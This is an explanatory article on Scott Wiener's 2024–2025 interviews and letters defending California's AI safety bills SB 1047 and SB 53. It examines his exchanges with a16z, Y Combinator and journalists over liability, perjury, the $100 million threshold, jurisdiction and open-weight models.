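# Scott Wiener's interviews defending California's AI safety bills SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–2025

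## How Wiener introduced SB 1047, September 2023 to May 2024

Scott Wiener is a Democratic politician who represented San Francisco in the California State Senate when he wrote two bills on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The first, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The second, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Wiener argued for both bills in podcasts, press interviews and open letters, often against investors and founders from his own city.

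Before his AI bills, Wiener was best known for his work on housing. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported SB 1047, credits him with the law that lets California homeowners build a second, smaller home on their land. He also wrote the state's 2018 law on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. His office cited that law in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* as an example of California leading the nation on technology, and he returned to it whenever an interviewer asked why a state should regulate AI. When he ran for Congress in 2026, his campaign billed him in *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* as the first American legislator to prove he could "take on Big Tech and pass sweeping AI guardrails".

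### What the bill required

SB 1047 changed several times. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, covers the 20 March text, an early version of the bill Wiener was defending that spring.

That text applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to any model that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office put the cost of training above the threshold at more than $100 million.

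The $100 million was at this stage an estimate, not a condition in the bill. If computing got cheaper, the same threshold would apply to developers with smaller budgets. The benchmark test could also cover models trained with less computing than the threshold. The committee's staff asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that the threshold would be obsolete within a year.

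The bill covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other threats of comparable severity. A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause such a harm and would find this significantly more difficult without it.

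The developer of a covered model then had to do the following:

1. Before training, decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.
2. If not, protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, follow recognised safety guidance, and write a safety and security protocol that specified its tests. The Division received a copy.
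3. After training, run the tests and see whether it could now make the determination.
4. If it still could not, put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and hold the model back if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause a critical harm.
5. Certify its compliance every year for as long as the model lacked a positive determination, over the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

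The state attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. A court could order a model shut down or deleted, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

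The trade coalition argued that the first step was a catch-22, since a developer cannot test a model before training it and could not train it before ruling out the danger. The committee's staff rejected this reading, and they seem to be right. The developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. The staff expected most developers to decide that they could not, and then to train under the protocol. The coalition had a stronger case when it complained that the bill was vague. Many of the definitions use the word "reasonable", and the guidance that developers had to follow included industry best practices that the industry had not yet settled. The staff shared some of this worry, and Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

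### From the salons to an outline bill

Wiener later described the bill's origin at length on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare and the University of Texas School of Law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that people he trusted at AI labs and startups had asked him to talk about AI safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where researchers described the promise and risks of their work. They worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs, and they wanted to explore a policy.

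Other accounts are similar. Astral Codex Ten quotes a New York Times report that places the salons in 2023. The blog also says that its author's former girlfriend once explained AI risk to Wiener, after working out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that Wiener became interested by talking with people in San Francisco who were thinking about these risks.

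In September 2023 Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 as SB 294. It was an "intent bill", which could not advance through the legislature at that point in the year but which lawmakers sometimes use to collect comments. His office said frontier AI developers would have to disclose which risks they tested for and what they would do if they found warning signs. A reviewing body would assess the plans and audit where needed. Developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would face "strong liability". The outline already included CalCompute and identity checks for cloud customers. The duties would depend on the amount of computing used, but the press release gave no number.

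Wiener says he then texted a link to people he expected to like or dislike the bill, including venture capitalists, and asked to meet. "It was like you could hear a pin drop," he told Frazier and Rozenshtein. He did not hold the silence against anyone, since they had companies to run. Before introducing SB 1047 in February 2024, he also sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill. He says some never really responded and others told him it looked reasonable.

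### The charge of secrecy

By the summer, critics were describing the process differently. Frazier, who disagrees with Wiener on many of these issues, summarized for him their accusation that it had been too insular, with "cloak and dagger" sessions that included only one side of the safety debate. Wiener called this "conspiracy-brain" and said he had been, if anything, "hyper transparent".

The published record mostly supports Wiener on the question of secrecy. The outline came out in September 2023, five months before the bill, with a public request for comments. It contained most of the bill's main ideas, so anyone who read it had fair warning. Even the bill's opponents describe inattention more than concealment. Anjney Midha is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that would lead the campaign against the bill in summer 2024. He said in a16z's *SB 1047 What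 You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* that founders and investors felt "blindsided". But Midha and Harris (2024) also wrote in *California's Senate Bill 1047* that the bill "wasn't garnering much attention" until the Senate passed it in May. The private messages are harder to check, because Wiener will not say who received the draft.

Trade associations were already objecting in the first three months after the bill's introduction, so Wiener overstates when he remembers that period as nearly silent. Politico's analysis of the bill as introduced reported opposition from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. By the hearing on 2 April, the Judiciary Committee could list nine organisations against it, some with detailed objections. Founders, investors and open-source developers, who generally do not employ anyone to track legislation in Sacramento, had not noticed the bill.

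In July 2024 Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet, alleged that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". The fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that regards AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Pirate Wires also said that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had a conflict of interest because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools that developers might buy to comply with the bill. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan had no plan to offer the audits in the bill. Pirate Wires objected that the company could still sell the testing tools an audit would use.

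Calvin gave a less dramatic account of the drafting. He said that after the outline came out, Wiener asked the fund and two other groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, to help turn it into full legislation. He said the groups gave technical advice, and Pirate Wires itself quoted him as saying that "Wiener and his staff made the final call". He told 80,000 Hours that Wiener was "very deeply in the details", unlike some legislators, who leave them to staff. Calvin has a stake in this account, but Wiener's office openly named all three groups as sponsors in the press release that introduced the bill.

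The complaint about one-sidedness is the part of the charge that holds up. An organisation founded to reduce catastrophic risk from AI helped work out the technical detail, and no group representing startups or open-source developers had a comparable role. Wiener says he asked such people and they did not reply. That may well be true, but it would still mean that nobody from those communities had gone through the text line by line. His later concessions on smaller developers suggest that this caused problems.

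### The case Wiener made in public

Little of this quarrel was visible in February 2024, when the news site Semafor interviewed Wiener. Albergotti (2024) opened the interview, *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, by asking why the state should add regulation if fear of lawsuits already makes companies limit their models. Wiener replied that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they do, and that some take safety more seriously than others. He mentioned one large corporation whose safety protocols had caused concern but would not name it, so the example is weak evidence, though his general point does not depend on it. "You can't just trust people to do what you want them to do," he said, adding that under a common standard the labs would also know what the state expected of them.

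He added that the bill would not change existing legal remedies. He did not have "enormous confidence" that Congress would act, and California had stepped in before on net neutrality and data privacy.

The other half of his case was that safety helps innovation, because unsafe products would undermine public confidence in AI. In May he cited the example of Cruise, the driverless-car company that had to stop operating after a single collision. Cruise lost the public's trust, but its competitor Waymo kept driving in San Francisco, so the example doesn't show that one company's disaster would hurt the whole industry, as Wiener's argument required. A catastrophe on the scale the bill addressed might have that wider effect.

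When Albergotti asked about the accelerationists, who want AI development to proceed with little or no restraint, Wiener said he had braced himself for people to yell at him, but they had not. Some people he had expected to hate the bill did not. More people seemed angry about another of his bills, which would have put speed limiters in new cars. He had also discussed the text with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, but declined to say whether they supported it.

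The calm ended in the spring, when Wiener recalls that a few large accelerationist accounts "had a meltdown" about the bill on Twitter. On 9 May he was the guest on *Governing Frontier AI, with CA Senator Scott Wiener, Author of SB 1047* (2024), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who build AI systems. The bill was by then under attack, and the interview covered the burden on developers, opposition from the big technology companies, open-source models, penalties and independent testing. Supporters of the bill were also pressing for changes on independent testing. The March text left outside audits to the developer's judgement, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had told the Judiciary Committee that companies "should not be grading their own homework". By August the bill required an annual audit.

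### The letter of 20 May

Eleven days after the podcast, Wiener (2024) answered the critics at length in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He stressed that he had "personally rejected" three stricter ideas that prominent people in AI had urged on him: requiring a state licence before releasing a frontier model, imposing strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for any damage a model caused, and letting any member of the public sue. Calvin likewise told 80,000 Hours that licensing and strict liability were among the proposals in circulation, and that many people in AI safety wanted something stronger than SB 1047.

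Each of the three refusals holds up against the March text, with some qualification.

- **Licensing.** A developer certified its own model and did not wait for permission. Still, it could not lawfully release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Wiener wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models", he went a little too far, and further down he explained that the attorney general could stop a release in the face of an imminent threat.
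- **Automatic liability.** The attorney general could recover damages for a catastrophe only if the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions.
- **Suits by the public.** The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue. They could already sue for negligence under ordinary California law, as Wiener pointed out himself, and the bill left that alone. He argued that it would even help developers, by spelling out what reasonable care meant for them.

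He also denied that the bill was on a fast track. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a public record of the bill's progress, supports this. After the April hearing, it lists further committee votes on 23 April and 6 May and a hearing on 16 May, all before the Assembly began considering the bill.

Wiener's letter answers Albergotti's question better than he did in February. He wrote that the testing many companies already did would "substantially meet" the bill's requirements. He still saw a need for a law because growing competition and investment were increasing the pressure to move fast and cut corners, so companies might not keep testing voluntarily. This argument doesn't rely on an unnamed culprit. It is also consistent with his admission that the models available in 2024 could not cause the harms in question, that the next generation probably could not either, and that perhaps no model ever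 would. If none ever did, he wrote, developers would have little to do beyond testing.

Wiener repeated what he had said from the beginning, that the bill would not affect startups. But he acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the wording could burden smaller developers and academic researchers, and said he was considering changes to the definitions of a covered model and a derivative model, meaning one built from an existing model. He promised a town hall meeting and pointed out that more than three months remained for amendments. The Senate passed the bill the next day by 32 votes to 1. The $100 million figure was added to the definition of a covered model in June.

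## The dispute with a16z and Y Combinator, June to August 2024

The Senate vote in May brought investors and founders into the argument. On 19 June a16z published an edited podcast interview, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, in which its partner Anjney Midha called for "zero liability at the model layer" and urged listeners to ring their Assembly members (Midha, 2024). Within days Y Combinator (YC), an accelerator that funds and advises young companies, sent a letter against the bill, which more than 140 AI founders signed. About half of the companies YC supported worked on AI, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the signatories welcomed the amendments Wiener had made so far, but that their main concerns remained.

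On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms point by point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He also complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had approached YC in 2023. a16z (2024) replied on 2 August in a fourteen-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The bill's text at the time was the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and neither side described it quite accurately.

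A few days after sending his letter, Wiener compared the fight to the one between the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in West Side Story. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Goldman (2024) for the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning pioneer who founded Google Brain, told her that he had given Wiener feedback on a call. Ng said that Wiener "didn't say much" and that the later changes to the bill had not addressed Ng's concerns or those of many others in technology.

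That is a little hard on Wiener, whose June amendments added the $100 million floor and narrowed the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. He told Kelsey Piper of Vox that this requirement had worried "person after person". In late July he also defended the bill before a sceptical audience at YC's headquarters, where Ng spoke next. But Ng and a16z wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the models alone. Midha proposed pursuing malicious users and investing in defences. Wiener could not have accepted that approach as an amendment, because it would have defeated the bill's purpose.

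### Prison

YC's most alarming charge was that people who write AI software could end up in jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of it, as reproduced in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. The charge arose because the bill required certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* gives the maximum sentence for perjury in California as four years.

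Wiener called this a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about what a model would do would not count.

a16z conceded that he was "generally correct" about this. It preferred the term from California's jury instructions, wilfulness, meaning that someone acts willingly and knows the facts in question. Its real objection was to what company officers would have to swear to. They had to describe the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause, and to assess the risk that the company's own safety protocol would fail to prevent them. An officer would have to decide which dangers to mention and might fear prosecution for leaving out a remote one. Lawyers would therefore advise listing everything, and the state would learn less from the result. a16z cited research on financial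 reporting which found that, past a certain point, more disclosure went with worse decisions by analysts. DeepLearning.AI, Ng's education company, raised a similar problem in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*: even leading researchers are unsure what harms models might cause, so how is a team of developers supposed to work it out and then swear to it?

Under the July text, a senior officer certified that the developer had complied with its safety duties, supplied those two assessments, and explained how he or she had checked. An officer who overlooked a danger would not be lying, unlike one who saw an alarming test result and reported a clean one. YC's charge was therefore false. a16z's narrower worry has some merit, because compliance depended on words like "reasonable safeguards", and an officer would be swearing to a judgement that a court might not share. That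 would not be perjury if the officer believed it, but a careful lawyer would understandably pad the document.

a16z was wrong about the timing, however. It protested that software developers had never before had to certify the risks of a product under penalty of perjury before putting it on the market. Under the July text the first certification was due within 30 days *after* release. The certificate before training belonged to the spring version's "positive safety determination", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had proposed deleting on 18 June. Midha attacked it the next day, and a coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published in June did the same, so some of the critics' best-known complaints were going out of date as they made them.

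Wiener gave up the perjury clause in August. The final text of the California Legislature asked only for an unsworn statement of compliance.

### Liability and fines

The second disagreement was over who should be liable when someone uses a model to do harm. YC wanted to hold the people who abuse the tools responsible. Midha compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident involving a car that its driver had modified, and the Chamber of Progress compared it to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

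Wiener answered, as he had in May, that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, no matter how much the model cost to train. Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could sue over safety. When Piper mentioned the objection that this was like making engine makers liable for car accidents, Wiener replied, "And they are." If the engine's design contributed to the crash, he said, the injured person can sue the engine's maker but has to prove negligence. He said he had made this argument to founders, investors and large technology companies and had never heard a rebuttal.

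The engine comparison is a good reply to Midha's demand for zero liability, because the maker of a component can be responsible even when someone else was driving. But it works best for defects. A terrorist who gets help from a model is more like the bank robber in the Mustang, and a court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse and what precautions were reasonable. Wiener also understated engine makers' liability. Earlier in the same interview he had said, correctly, that strict liability is the rule for most products, so a person injured by a defective engine often doesn't need to prove negligence.

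a16z did offer a rebuttal in August. Contracts between developers and users govern most software, it wrote, and courts generally do not let people bring negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract already covers. This is true as far as it goes, but it has little to do with the disasters in the bill. The victims of a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid would mostly have no contract with the developer, and many would have suffered injury as well as financial loss.

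a16z was on firmer ground when it listed what the bill added. The July text contained detailed duties, annual outside audits from 2028, and fines for violations from 2026 onwards. It also cancelled any contract term by which a developer tried to waive liability for breaking the rules or shift it to customers. The fines depended on the cost of the computing power used in training, at market prices:

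| Cost of computing | Maximum fine, first violation (10%) | Maximum fine, later violation (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |

Damages could be added to any fine. By comparison, the maximum fine in Wiener's later bill, SB 53, fell from $10 million to $1 million during its passage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

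In his letter Wiener played down these powers. He wrote that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", and Goldman repeated the claim in Fortune. The claim was wrong, because the July text made it unlawful to break any of the safety requirements and let the attorney general sue to enforce them all. A company that skipped its safety tests could have faced a fine even if its model never hurt anyone. The previous version, which was current when Wiener wrote his letter two days before the July text, also allowed fines without prior harm.

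Only orders to modify, shut down or delete a model depended on harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and injury to one person, property damage or theft was enough. Even so, a16z exaggerated when it warned that startups might suddenly lose access to a model because the attorney general had ordered a shutdown. The attorney general could only ask a court to order one.

This mistake undermines Wiener's main comparison. He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than liability under existing law, and in one respect it was, since far fewer people could sue over far fewer models. But a negligence claim requires an injury, and the state could act under SB 1047 without one. That power was arguably the most useful part of a bill meant to prevent disasters. Wiener seems to have valued it too. The Nation (2024) reported that he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm when Anthropic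 proposed in the summer that the state should mostly wait for a catastrophe.

a16z also called the bill unnecessary, because federal law already punishes people who build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. Those laws punish the attacker. They do not require the company whose model helped him to have tested it first, and Wiener thought that it should.

### Startups and the $100 million floor

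Wiener responded to the objections about both prison and liability by saying that startups had nothing to fear, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. "This is not about regulating startups," he told a committee, according to a CalMatters transcript of the hearing. He blamed online "scare tactics" for the idea that the bill would cover tiny companies.

Some of the charges were easy to dismiss. YC suggested that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or a social media feed, but either would have qualified only if its training had used 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing. Midha asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries, buying data and paying people to give feedback on a model's answers. The July text counted only computing power, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. It was less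 clear about whether earlier training runs counted, which Midha had also asked.

a16z's interviewer also claimed that a 1990s Macintosh would have exceeded the bill's limits, and a16z compared them to old export controls on supercomputers that would now catch a smartphone. This confuses speed with quantity. Those controls measured how many operations a machine could perform per second, whereas SB 1047 counted all the operations in a training run. a16z's own letter gives the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that rate the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26.

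a16z's claim that even early-stage startups "routinely exceed" the $100 million threshold was more serious, but its evidence was that many had *raised* more than that from investors. A company can raise $100 million and spend it on staff, on running its product or on several smaller models. Wiener pointed out that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 FLOP. Still, a young company that did spend $100 million on one large training run would have been covered, and venture capitalists would call some such companies startups. Wiener's promise really concerned the size of the training run, not the age of the firm.

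Wiener was also wrong to say that "only" models above $100 million were covered, as a16z noticed. Under the July text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became the developer of a new covered model, whatever the cost. Wiener had mentioned this rule in only one paragraph of his letter. But at the 2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, more than most startups could afford. In August Wiener added a $10 million minimum for the cost of fine-tuning.

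a16z went on to claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It pointed to the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included copies with only minor changes. But the duties fell on the "developer", and the text reserved that word for whoever trained the covered model or fine-tuned it above the threshold. A startup that made small changes to someone else's model had no safety duties under the bill. The original developer had to consider what such changes might make possible, which created a different problem for companies that give their models away.

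#### Two forecasts about cost

The two sides also disagreed about what would happen as AI advanced. a16z predicted that the bill would soon reach many more companies. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, up from none sixteen months earlier, and noted that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that the number of covered models would probably triple within a year.

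However, 3 × 10^25 FLOP was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and a16z was counting models trained from scratch. The threshold for those was 10^26, and none were covered yet, so there was no existing number to triple. One of a16z's three examples, Meta's Llama 3.1, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At a16z's growth rate, a successor would pass 10^26 in about eight months, so it was reasonable to expect covered models soon, but the first would come from companies like Meta.

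a16z also appealed to Moore's Law, the long-running trend for chips to get cheaper and more powerful, as making it a "virtual certainty" that the bill would reach many startups. For models trained from scratch, it pointed the other way. If the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as much of it, so a developer can train a larger model without being covered. Midha's complaint that efficient small models would soon match the large ones of 2024 had been a good objection to the spring version, which covered models of similar performance. Wiener dropped that test in June.

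The journalist Timothy B. Lee had the opposite worry, that the bill might cover too few models. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, he observed that laboratories were learning to make mid-sized models that beat the previous generation's largest ones. If this continued, they might never want to spend $100 million on training a model, and the bill could become "toothless". Lee argued that a model's danger depends on what it can do, so a law that exempted ever more powerful models would fail by its supporters' own standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the new floor "severely weakens" it.

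Lee did not think this was the most likely outcome. Some people expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training clusters by 2030, and he guessed that costs would fall in between, above $100 million but still low enough for Meta to give models away. Developers rarely publish the full cost of a training run, so it is hard to say whose forecast has been more accurate. Both could also come true if the largest developers spend far more than $100 million while others spend less than that to train models as dangerous as those that worried Wiener in 2024.

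No official could have corrected for this. The Frontier Model Division could change the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. This limit protected startups from a zealous regulator, and a16z gave Wiener too little credit for it when it complained of "unchecked discretion". It did not cover fine-tuning, where the July text let the Division set the threshold without a minimum cost. Wiener was soon ready to drop the Division, and told Lawfare on 5 August that he was "not wedded" to it.

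### Leaving California

YC argued that the bill would not apply to companies outside California, and that this created "a massive incentive" to move. Midha predicted that most startups would have to relocate to friendlier states or countries.

Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing. He wrote that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, and that no leading laboratory would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. He told Piper that a company in Miami would still have to comply unless it was going to "disconnect from California". He was also scornful of claims by some in the industry that Miami and Austin were the new centres of technology, saying that San Francisco had quickly come "roaring back".

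According to a16z, the bill did not make coverage depend on whether a developer did business in California, dealt with Californians or had any other connection with the state. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders unless the legislature indicates otherwise, so a16z argued that a developer could escape the bill by leaving California.

a16z was right about the words. The July text defined a developer as a "person" who trains a covered model, and a person as any individual, company or other non-governmental group. Neither the safety duties nor the enforcement section mentioned doing business in California. Wiener was describing how he expected the bill to work, and he could have settled the matter by adding one clause.

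A developer in Texas would not necessarily have been exempt from the bill. Its definition of a developer had no geographical limit, so read literally it covered developers everywhere. A court might well have narrowed the definition, but a company that offers a model to Californians is acting in California, and the bill forbade making a dangerous model available to the public. The duties that applied *before* training would have been harder to enforce against a laboratory that did all its training elsewhere. Wiener's reading was therefore plausible for the release of a model but less plausible for its development.

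a16z's position had a difficulty of its own. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it placed a heavy burden on trade between the states. Lawyers often make arguments in the alternative, but the more firmly a16z insisted that the bill stopped at the border, the weaker this second argument became.

Neither side had much evidence about whether companies would *want* to leave. Wiener relied on the industry's record of false alarms, especially over the privacy law. By the end of the summer he was calling the prediction a "tired argument", in a reply to OpenAI that Longterm Wiki reproduces. a16z answered that California had ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs since 2022. Those figures count against Wiener's account of a quick recovery, but they cover the whole technology sector,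 so they are little evidence of whether an AI laboratory would move to avoid safety tests. Wiener kept pointing out that the largest laboratories had already promised to do those tests.

a16z's better example was Europe, where Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products because of regulation. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the Bay Area, also cited Meta in a letter of 7 August that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Wiener's answer to YC does not deal with this second possibility. If the bill followed the customer, as he said, a company gained nothing by moving its offices to Austin, but it could still avoid the rules by keeping a model from Californians.

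## Open-weight models, safety testing and catastrophic risk, July and August 2024

The fear that companies would withhold their models was strongest among people who built on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Wiener discussed the subject at YC's headquarters on 25 July 2024. Two days earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, was by far the most powerful open-weight model yet.

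Wiener told the audience, "I support open source," using the industry's looser term for open-weight models. Understanding AI reported that he denied wanting to shut it down. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at the same event that open-weight models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market. Ng complained that he would struggle to know what the bill required of him.

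### Why open weights were a special problem

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block a user, fix a weakness or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. Lee explained in Understanding AI why this made the bill hard to comply with:

1. A developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with, say, a cyberattack or a bomb.
2. It publishes the weights, and strangers download copies.
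3. Someone fine-tunes a copy to remove the refusals, which researchers have shown to be easy.
4. Under the July text, the developer needed "reasonable assurance" that neither its model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
5. The developer cannot control what strangers do with their copies, so its lawyers might well tell it to keep the weights private.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 38 percent of the bill's threshold, but the bill might well have covered its successor. Many startups use Meta's models because they cannot afford to train their own, and Lee feared a market split between strong proprietary models and much weaker free ones.

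Lee compared the rule to asking truck makers to certify that nobody would turn their trucks into bombs. He also pointed out that a model that helps people attack computer systems may help defenders even more, and that a court might not let Meta count this in its favour. Mowshowitz told him that if the bill stopped a release, somebody should have stopped it anyway.

Both could be right about different models. Piper acknowledged, when she put the objection to Wiener, that few people would want to publish the weights of a model that could really help someone kill thousands. The worry was that nervous companies would also withhold models that were probably harmless.

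Wiener answered by citing two amendments he had already made. One removed the requirement that developers be able to shut down models no longer in their possession. The other made anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough responsible for the result in place of the original developer.

The shutdown amendment fully met the complaint behind it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model and any copies that the developer controls. The fine-tuning amendment achieved much less. Responsibility passed to the new developer only if fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 79 percent of the computing that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the original developer remained responsible for the modifications that worried critics most.

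### "Proving a negative"

On 5 August Lawfare published a podcast interview, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, by Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024). Frazier asked how a developer could prove that its model would not cause a catastrophe. Wiener replied that developers didn't have to prove this, but did have to test their models sensibly and, if they found a real risk of catastrophe, take reasonable steps to reduce it. He did not want to make them eliminate risk, because requiring that could itself do harm by stifling innovation.

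He was right about the bill's text, which specified that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty" (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). But a developer would still have had to guess how much assurance was enough.

Frazier then asked how a laboratory that released a model as capable as Llama 3.1 could give reasonable assurance about versions that a bad actor abroad had slightly changed. Wiener said he was "not a technologist" and that Frazier should ask an expert in testing. He mentioned red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and said that Meta was already promising to do this kind of work. Meta could do that testing and still not know what other people would turn its model into after release.

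Wiener could have answered better by saying that a laboratory can remove the refusals from its own model and test what is left. The bill's final text required developers to describe how their tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If the stripped model gives an attacker little help, the laboratory has a good reason to publish the weights, though it can't foresee every later improvement. If the model gives a lot of help, the laboratory has to keep the weights private. The bill did restrict open-weight models to that extent, and Wiener would have been more convincing if he had said so.

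Wiener saw large benefits in letting outsiders inspect and improve a model, but he would not exempt open-weight models from the bill because he thought they could do harm like any others. When Frazier asked whether he would amend the bill if reasonable assurance proved infeasible for some of them, he said only that he was open to discussion.

#### Models, uses and big companies

Frazier also asked whether California's AI bills might together drive experts out of the state. Wiener responded by raising the argument, also made by Ng and a16z, for regulating uses of AI instead of models. He wanted to regulate both. He said that someone who uses a model to make a deepfake should be held responsible, and that a developer should make its model less likely to help shut down the grid if it reasonably can. He added that some of the people recommending laws on uses also opposed those laws. That is a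 fair point about the industry's lobbying, but it doesn't show that regulating models is a good idea.

Wiener's reply on regulatory capture, the risk that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, was also incomplete. He said Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be odd if it served their interests. This is decent evidence that they had not designed it, but Frazier had asked who would influence the details after it passed. On that question, Wiener could point to a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the rules. The final text gave the community one of nine seats and barred all members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated.

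### Catastrophes before jobs

A month earlier, NPR (2024) had asked Wiener about his priorities. The copy of the interview on the website of New Hampshire Public Radio, a member station, is titled *Calif. bill would take steps to ensure AI models won't cause catastrophic events* (2024) and dated 2 July. The host, A Martínez, suggested that many people worried more about losing their jobs than about nuclear war. Wiener said that catastrophic risk was not the only challenge, and that lawmakers were already dealing with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination. He compared AI to social media, which governments had left alone for years while it did real harm, and asked, "Why don't we get ahead of the risk for once?"

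This is a reasonable case for acting early, but it doesn't answer the question about jobs, which Wiener never mentioned. The comparison with social media is also imperfect, because governments had failed to respond to harm that was already visible, whereas Wiener was asking them to respond to harms that, by his own account, existing models could not yet cause.

Frazier ended the Lawfare interview by asking for Wiener's "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Wiener declined to give a number, though he recalled that Khan had said 15 percent and others anything from 1 to 40. He said he was not a "doomer" and was thinking of attacks on power grids and banks, which criminals already attempt.

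The bill's definition of critical harm fits that description because it started at $500 million of damage. The definition also covered a model acting largely on its own, which is closer to what people worried about extinction have in mind. According to Lee, Hendrycks, whose group co-sponsored the bill, put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk at 80 percent. Legislators could vote for the bill without sharing that estimate, and Wiener had good political reasons to distance himself from it.

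### Lofgren and the missing standards

Representative Zoe Lofgren did not accept the distinction. In her letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs.

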